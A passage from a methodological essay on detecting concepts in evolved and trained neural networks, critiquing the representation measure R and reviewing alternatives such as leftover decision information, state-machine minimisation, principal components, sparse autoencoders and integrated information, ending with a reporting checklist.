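Here X is the state of the whole network and Xᵢ is the state of one unit. SI is the information that the network carries from one step to the next, minus what each unit carries about its own next state. It can be computed without a concept list. SI rose during evolution in both types of network, and the difference between them was marginal. So the weighted networks were combining information across units about as much as the Markov Brains were. That doesn't show that they stored any of it, because a network can also combine its current sensor readings. Marstaller and colleagues say that SI does not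 allow conclusions about memory.

Unlisted concepts or the cut at zero could therefore still explain the near-zero correlation. The 200 networks may also have ended up so similar in fitness that there was little variation for R to correlate with. The correlation of −0.10 shows that R, as measured, does not identify the fitter weighted networks, but it does not show how much those networks represent.

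Even for Markov Brains, a network's rank in R accounts for only about 30% of the variation in its rank in fitness (0.55² ≈ 0.30), so other concepts could account for some of the rest.

### Where the 2018 list came from

Hintze and colleagues cite two earlier works in support of their three concepts, the 2013 paper and *Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* (2015). Hintze and Adami co-wrote both, as well as the 2018 paper. Shared authorship is normal and doesn't make a result wrong, but a second experiment adds support for the list only if it tests the list in a new way.

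The 2013 paper did not compare its concepts with any others. The 2015 experiment used the same kind of world and took R from the earlier paper. It tested whether rewarding R helps evolution, without restating the concepts or trying different ones. So the two citations reflect a single choice of concepts, made in 2013.

Kirkpatrick, whose 2021 dissertation continues this work, says the practitioner must choose the world states carefully and should look for concepts that are useful for solving the task or likely to predict performance. This is sensible advice for improving performance. But if the experimenter picks concepts *because* they should predict performance, a later finding that R rises with performance is partly a test of the experimenter's judgement, and is weaker evidence about whether the network encodes other concepts.

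The rules of the task provide some independent support. Whether the agent should catch or avoid a block depends on the block's size, and where the block will land depends on its position and direction of drift. A successful agent's behaviour must therefore reflect all three facts. But the hidden units need not store them as three separate answers, since the agent with the unit for "the fact that matters" behaves just as well.

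### Rewarding networks for R

The 2015 experiment also raises a problem of its own, because it made R part of the reward. In Kirkpatrick's version of the method, the score that decides how often a network reproduces is

W = 1.1^(C − I) × (1 + R/3)

where C is the number of trials the agent gets right and I is the number it gets wrong. The 3 is the highest R that three yes-or-no concepts could give. Raising R from 0 to 1 bit multiplies the score by 1.33, which is worth about as much as turning one and a half failures into successes.

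Selection then favours networks that encode the listed concepts, whether or not they use them. A unit that encodes the block's size but that no gate reads adds nothing to the ordinary score, but it can help the agent reproduce when the score also rewards the listed information. Once an agent performs the task perfectly, it can raise its score only by encoding more of that information. If an experimenter later finds size, side and direction in such a network, they may be there only because the score rewarded them.

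The reward would be just as effective at getting networks to encode a useless concept, as long as they could infer it. For example, the list might contain "the block started in an even-numbered column", which an agent could work out from the time of first contact and the direction of drift. Selection would then favour networks that encoded it, and a representation matrix would show it as one of their concepts.

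The 2015 results support this reasoning. When the researchers selected networks on R alone, ignoring how well they caught blocks, R still rose. The researchers also point out that an agent may represent an approaching threat but fail to respond to it.

Their purpose, however, was to make evolution work better, and they have a reasonable case. In earlier work, the populations that failed to produce a perfect block-catcher usually got stuck at about 80 per cent of the maximum. A mutation that gives a network a new piece of memory often changes nothing at first, because no other part of the network uses that memory yet. Under the ordinary score, such a mutation is neutral and can disappear by chance. If the score rewards R, the mutation has an immediate advantage and stays in the population long enough for a later mutation to use the memory.

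*Information-theoretic neuro-correlates boost evolution of cognitive systems* compares eight neuro-correlates, which are measurements of a network that might go with good performance, using 128 runs of 10,000 generations for each. Five improved average performance on the block-catching task: R, the length of the genome, the sparseness of the wiring, the longest of the shortest paths between units, and a measure of information integration related to SI. Genome length and sparseness helped most.

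That comparison weakens the experiment as evidence for the concept list. Genome length involves no concepts, yet rewarding it improved performance more than rewarding R did. The explanation about neutral mutations also doesn't require the list to be right, because any reward that preserves spare machinery could help. A list of irrelevant facts would probably help less than a good one, since the machinery it preserved would be less useful, but the 2015 experiment didn't test such a list.

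Kirkpatrick tested the method much more thoroughly:

| Test | Result of rewarding R |
|---|---|
| Standard task, 800 runs of 40,000 generations | Higher performance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷) |
| Eight combinations of block sizes and sensor gap | Higher performance in all eight |
| Evolved agents tested on block sizes they had not met | Better in three of eight cases, no significant difference in five |
| Sensor noise added only after evolution | No significant difference |
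| Sensor noise present during evolution | Higher performance |
| Four other types of gate | Higher average performance at the end of evolution |

He also reports that networks rewarded for R needed far fewer of the starting conditions during evolution to perform about as well as those evolved on the full set. The gains on new block sizes were small. But he had set out to check whether faster evolution made networks worse at generalising or coping with noise, and he found no sign that it did.

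Kirkpatrick also looked for the reason. In networks that mix several kinds of gate, short feedback loops made up about 8 per cent of the connections whether or not the reward was used. The mutations along the lines of descent differed, as did their effects on R and fitness. He concludes that the method works by changing the course of evolution rather than by producing a different kind of network, which agrees with the argument about neutral mutations.

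These results are good evidence that rewarding R helps to evolve better block-catchers. They are not evidence that block-catchers would encode size, side and direction without that reward, because the score favored networks that encoded those concepts. Selection rewarded the 2013 and 2018 networks only for catching and avoiding blocks, so they don't have this problem, though their R can still mislead in all the ways described above.

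## Checking a concept list and finding missing concepts

R covers only the concepts on the list, so it cannot show whether the list is complete. The agent's moves provide a separate check. The list is enough to account for the agent's decisions if the sensors and listed concepts together determine its next move. If the hidden units still help predict that move, they hold information that the list leaves out.

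### Leftover decision information

The amount that the hidden units add is

L = I(M : A | S, C)

Here M is the state of the hidden units (plus the motors, if gates can read them), S is the current sensor reading, C is the set of answers to all the listed concepts, and A is the next action. L, the leftover decision information, is standard conditional mutual information with C added to the condition.

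Suppose the unit that stores "approaching" fully determines the action, so the agent stays put when the unit is on and moves left when it is off. As before, all the sensors are off, and the block's position and motion are independent.

| Listed concepts | Leftover decision information (bits) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Position | 1 |
| Motion | 1 |
| Position and motion jointly | 0 |
| Approaching | 0 |

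If we know only that the block is on the left, it is equally likely to be approaching or receding, so the unit provides a full bit of information about the action. The same is true if we know only the block's direction of motion. Position and motion together determine whether the block is approaching, so the unit adds no information once we know both. We therefore have to condition on the concepts jointly.

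In a deterministic Markov Brain, S and M together determine the next action if M includes every non-sensor unit that gates can read. L is then H(A|S,C), the uncertainty about the action once the sensors and the concepts are known. With an empty concept list, L is H(A|S), which Marstaller and colleagues calculated in 2013 and called "unpredicted entropy". This entropy rose as the Markov Brains evolved, which left more for a concept list to explain. The researchers' logs contained all the data needed to calculate how much of it their four concepts explain, but they did not report that figure.

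They counted four motor states, but these produce only three actions, since the agent stands still whether its two motors are both off or both on. Merging the two standing-still states before calculating L prevents a difference that doesn't affect the next move from counting as a decision.

A positive L also helps to find the missing concept. The experimenter can look for pairs of rows in the log that have the same sensor reading and the same answers to every listed question, but different next actions. If the list includes only position, one such pair is a block on the left moving left and a block on the left moving right. Comparing them suggests that the missing concept is motion. Calculating L for single units and small groups then shows which of them account for the different actions. The missing item may not be a fact about the block. For example, an agent that alternates between two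 actions has a leftover of 1 bit until the list includes whether the step number is even.

If the leftover is zero, the listed concepts are enough to predict the actions in these trials, but the network may not use them. Showing that it does requires altering the hidden units. In the table, the leftover is zero for two different lists, but the unit stores only one fact.

A list can also bring L to zero just by being long. If a deterministic network starts every trial in the same state, the trial and the step determine what it does. Eleven yes-or-no concepts are enough to give each of the 1,600 rows of a 2013 log its own combination of values, and L is then zero for every such network, even a random one. The experimenter should therefore compare the list with nonsense lists of the same length, made by moving each trial's sequence of concept values to another trial. A good list should leave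 much less unexplained than the nonsense lists do. The list must exclude concepts such as "the agent is about to move left", because they predict the action by definition.

### Searching all the yes-or-no splits

Comparing rows by eye works only if someone notices the right difference, but a program can try every yes-or-no question the existing list allows. Three concepts combine into eight world states, which can be labelled "yes" or "no" in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Two of these labellings give every state the same answer, and the rest form pairs that are identical except that "yes" and "no" are swapped, which leaves 127 splits. Adding a fourth concept, such as whether the block is in the upper half of its fall, gives 16 states and 32,767 splits.

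With only position and motion, there are seven splits of the four world states. Two are the original concepts, and the "approaching" unit scores 0 for both. A third is "approaching" itself, for which the unit scores 1 bit. The other four separate one world state from the remaining three, for example "on the left and moving left", and the unit scores 0.31 bits for each. The highest possible score for those four splits is their entropy, which is only 0.81 bits, so it helps to report each score as a share of its maximum.

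Of the 127 splits of eight states, 35 put four states on each side. These 35 include size, side and direction, combinations such as "approaching", and the question "which fact matters for a block of this size?" from the invented agent whose information looked smeared. The search cannot find a concept that the eight states don't distinguish, so if the base list omits the block's height, no split can represent it.

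Searching this widely makes chance matches likely. Scoring 127 splits on ten hidden units means 1,270 tests, and a 5 per cent error rate would produce about 64 false positives in a network that encoded nothing. With 32,767 splits, there would be over 16,000. Researchers therefore have to confirm candidates on trials that they did not use to find them.

The block-catching task of Hintze and colleagues has only 64 starting conditions, 16 for each combination of block size and direction. Using every second starting column to find candidate concepts and the others to confirm them leaves eight trials per combination in each half. But neighbouring columns can produce nearly identical trials, so a coincidence in one half may recur in the other. Dropping blocks from other heights would provide trials that differ more, if the agent still performs well on them.

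Nonsense concepts are a further safeguard. As in the search for groups of units, the experimenter repeats the entire search on data shuffled between whole trials. A real candidate should score higher than nearly all the top candidates from those repetitions.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, used a similar two-stage procedure on a gradient-trained image network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each of 64 neurons, a program compared the images that activated the neuron strongly with those that hardly activated it, and searched a large concept hierarchy drawn from Wikipedia for a label that separated the two sets. The researchers then collected up to 100 new images per label from the web and confirmed a label if at least 80 per cent of the images used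 for this check activated the neuron.

Only 32 of the 64 neurons passed the first check, and 29 of those also responded significantly more to images of their own concept than to images of other concepts. One neuron labelled "cars" shows why the second check is necessary. It was active for 97.5 per cent of the car images in the first check, but in the second its average activity was 1.66 for cars and 1.59 for everything else.

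A neuron's label can hold up on new images and still be hard to interpret. Six of the confirmed neurons have the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scene types, so they may reflect the network's answer more than the evidence it uses. Another confirmed neuron has the label "broccoli, cheese", but it might respond to food in general or to something that often appears next to food. More pictures of broccoli and cheese could not distinguish these possibilities.

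### Reading the network's rules and states

Other methods start from the network instead of a concept list. The most direct method for a deterministic Markov Brain is to extract its logic. Marstaller and colleagues did this with a program that rewrites a network's transition table using only AND, OR and NOT. It produced the eight exact but epistemically opaque rules described earlier.

The rules can still suggest concepts. The sensors are numbered from 0 on the left to 3 on the right. According to the rules, whenever unit 12 is off, unit 7 copies sensor 2 for one step. Unit 12 then comes on if exactly one of unit 7 and sensor 3 is on (it also comes on if sensor 1 and unit 7 are both off). The network therefore sometimes compares sensor 3's current reading with sensor 2's reading one step earlier. If the agent stays still and the block moves right, the two readings match. This looks like part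 of a detector for movement to the right, though a wide block moving left can also produce a match. The experimenter can add "sensor 3 repeats the previous reading of sensor 2" to the list and measure how well it accounts for unit 12.

That interpretation required knowing where the sensors are and how blocks move, and neither fact is in the rules. Marstaller and colleagues note that finding the shortest set of rules is probably computationally intractable, so another program could produce a different set that is just as exact but suggests different concepts.

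A second option is to treat the whole network as a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and moves between them according to its input. *Markov Brains* describes how to draw the machine's diagram by recording the network's state at every step and adding an arrow for each observed transition. The example network receives a periodic tone through a single sensor, so each arrow needs only a 0 or a 1 as its label. A block-catching network has eight possible sensor readings, so the experimenter must either draw an arrow for each reading or hold some sensors fixed. If the network has continuous values, the experimenter must also decide how to divide them into discrete states.

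The states in such a diagram have labels like "28,753", which is just the pattern of active units read as a binary number. Many of the states may also differ in ways that never affect behaviour. A textbook method for simplifying state machines merges them:

1. Put two hidden states in the same group if, for every sensor reading, they lead to the same next action.
2. If some sensor reading sends two members of a group to different groups, separate them.
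3. Repeat step 2 until no group changes.

Two states are grouped together only if the agent would behave identically from then on, whatever it sensed. Suppose one unit stores "approaching" and sets the action, while another stores motion but no gate reads it. Their four joint states merge into two groups, approaching and receding, and the unread unit disappears from the description.

The groups are constructed to capture all the decision information. Their number also sets a minimum length for the concept list. Five groups, for example, need at least three yes-or-no concepts, because two can distinguish at most four groups. To interpret a group, the experimenter lists the world states in which it occurs and looks for a fact those states share, so a person again has to name the groups.

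The result can also depend on which trials were logged. In step 1, "every sensor reading" could mean every reading that occurred with that hidden state in the log, or every reading that is possible in the game. Using only the log leaves some arrows missing, and there may then be several ways to merge the remaining states. A Markov Brain's gates can supply the missing arrows, but the method may then separate two states because of a situation the agent never meets.

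### Principal components

Weighted networks can have too many distinct states for such a diagram. Principal component analysis, which needs no labels, instead finds the direction in which their activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

*Concept Learning in the Wild* (Shoham, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to NeuroSAT, a network trained by gradient descent to solve Boolean satisfiability problems. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", and solving it means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause has at least one true part. NeuroSAT refines its solution over many rounds and stores 128 numbers for each clause, variable and negated variable.

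Two components explained about 98 per cent of the variance. The sign of the first component gives the truth value that the network currently assigns to a variable. The size of that component tracks the variable's support, the term in satisfiability research for the number of clauses that only this variable makes true. Changing a variable with high support would make many clauses false, so it is usually best not to change it.

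The encoding was less accurate when the network failed. On one set of hard problems, 81 per cent of the zero-support cases fell in the expected range when NeuroSAT found a solution, compared with 60 per cent when it ended close to a solution and 46 per cent when it ended far from one. Shoham and colleagues also used one of the concepts they found to speed up WalkSAT, an older hand-written algorithm, by a factor of about 1.5. The speed-up shows that the concept is useful for the task, but it does not directly test whether NeuroSAT uses it.

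The researchers found the directions without labels, but to recognise support in them, they relied on concepts that people had already developed for solving these problems. An equally useful concept without a name would have been harder to spot. The researchers also left out general satisfiability problems, on which NeuroSAT does poorly. They averaged the variation over 500 rounds and all the problems in each set, which could hide a concept that matters only briefly.

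A direction that explains a large share of the variance is also not necessarily important. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues described earlier, a fact that a network used perfectly well explained only about 5 per cent of the variance. Principal components are particularly unsuitable for the XOR codes of Markov Brains, because if two units encode a concept only jointly and each is on half the time, no direction in their activity separates "yes" from "no".

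### Sparse autoencoders

Two components can describe only two directions, while a large network may encode thousands of facts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and tries to rebuild each pattern of activity from just a few of them:

x ≈ Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Here x is the recorded activity, dⱼ is the direction of feature j, and zⱼ is that feature's activation, which is usually zero. People or language models then label the features by looking at what activates them. By 2024, researchers had found recognisable features in small language models, including ones for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and had scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

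The evidence since then is mixed. SAEBench, a set of tests from 2025, scores autoencoders on measures such as how well they reconstruct the network's activity and how closely individual features match known concepts. Researchers took good scores as evidence that the features were real. Other studies from 2025 found that the features generalised poorly to new tasks, did worse than alternatives in practical uses, and depended on the autoencoder's random starting values.

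*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on artificial activity patterns built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, an autoencoder design called TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that the method can work. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the most common ones.

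The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while fixing some parts at random values, or keeping them close to random values. These baselines scored nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
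| Editing a model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

So high scores on these measures are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own concepts. The measures also can't show that trained features are meaningless, because they barely separate good features from random ones. One of the baselines also has more freedom than "near-random" suggests, because its directions can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature while keeping the required similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

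A sparse autoencoder would probably be of little use for studying a block-catcher. The dictionaries in this study had 32 times as many features as there were values to describe, so a network with ten hidden units would get 320 features. A small network might not visit that many different states, so the autoencoder could give each state its own feature and reveal nothing the states have in common. For larger evolved networks, researchers would also have to check their choices of dictionary size, number of features active at once and labels. Autoencoders with random parts would be a sensible control.

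### "Concepts" in integrated information theory

Some papers on evolved block-catchers count concepts without a list because they use the word in a different sense, taken from integrated information theory, which was developed to explain consciousness. In this theory, a concept is a causal mechanism inside the network, made up of one or more units in a particular state. That state limits which states the network could have been in one step earlier and which it can enter next. The mechanism counts as a concept if cutting it at its weakest point changes those limits, because it then does something that its parts do not do separately.

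*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) applied this definition to Markov Brains with up to four hidden units. Four units form 15 non-empty groups, so a network can have at most 15 concepts. The networks evolved on four block-catching tasks that required different amounts of memory. In the easiest task, one sensor reading could be enough to tell the block sizes apart, while the hardest required combining readings from at least three time steps. The average rank correlation between fitness and the number of concepts along the lines of descent was 0.38 for the easiest task and 0.71 for the hardest.

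The count measures how many irreducible mechanisms a network has, not what they are about, so it doesn't show that the fitter networks encoded more facts about blocks. In one network, two hidden units that are both on form a concept that leads to a state in which the right motor is on. Albantakis and colleagues say that an outside observer could interpret this concept as "keep going right". They based that reading on the agent's behavior and left a fuller interpretation of the concepts outside their study. They also averaged the counts over the states that each network visited in 128 trials, so different trials could give a different number.

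The two meanings can still be useful together. The causal analysis can pick out groups of units worth examining, and R can then measure which facts about the block those groups carry. But this is practical only for small networks. *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues, 2011) applied an earlier measure of integration to maze-solving agents. Calculating that measure involves searching every way of dividing a network into parts. A network of ten units can be divided in 115,975 ways, and the largest networks for which the researchers managed the calculation had 18 units.

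### A reporting checklist

A paper that claims to have found concepts in an evolved network should report:

1. The exact definition of each concept, including ties, who chose it and why, and whether any earlier work tested alternatives.
2. When in each time step the program recorded the world, the sensors and the hidden units.
3. Which units count as internal, whether they include the motors, and how the analysis cut any continuous values.
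4. How often each concept is true, how much the concepts overlap once the sensor reading is known, and the highest R that each could reach.
5. R for single units, for small groups and for all units together, with chance scores from shuffling whole trials.
6. The same representation matrix under at least one recoding of the list.
7. The leftover decision information with no list, with the full list and with each concept removed in turn, next to the results for nonsense lists of the same length.
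8. How many alternative concepts or splits the researchers tried, including those they rejected, and which trials they used to find and to confirm the winners.
9. The same measurements on unevolved networks and on runs that failed.
10. Whether selection rewarded R or anything else that depends on the list.
11. What happened when the researchers altered the units said to hold each concept, or a statement that they did not try.
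12. The networks and complete logs, so that others can test a different list.
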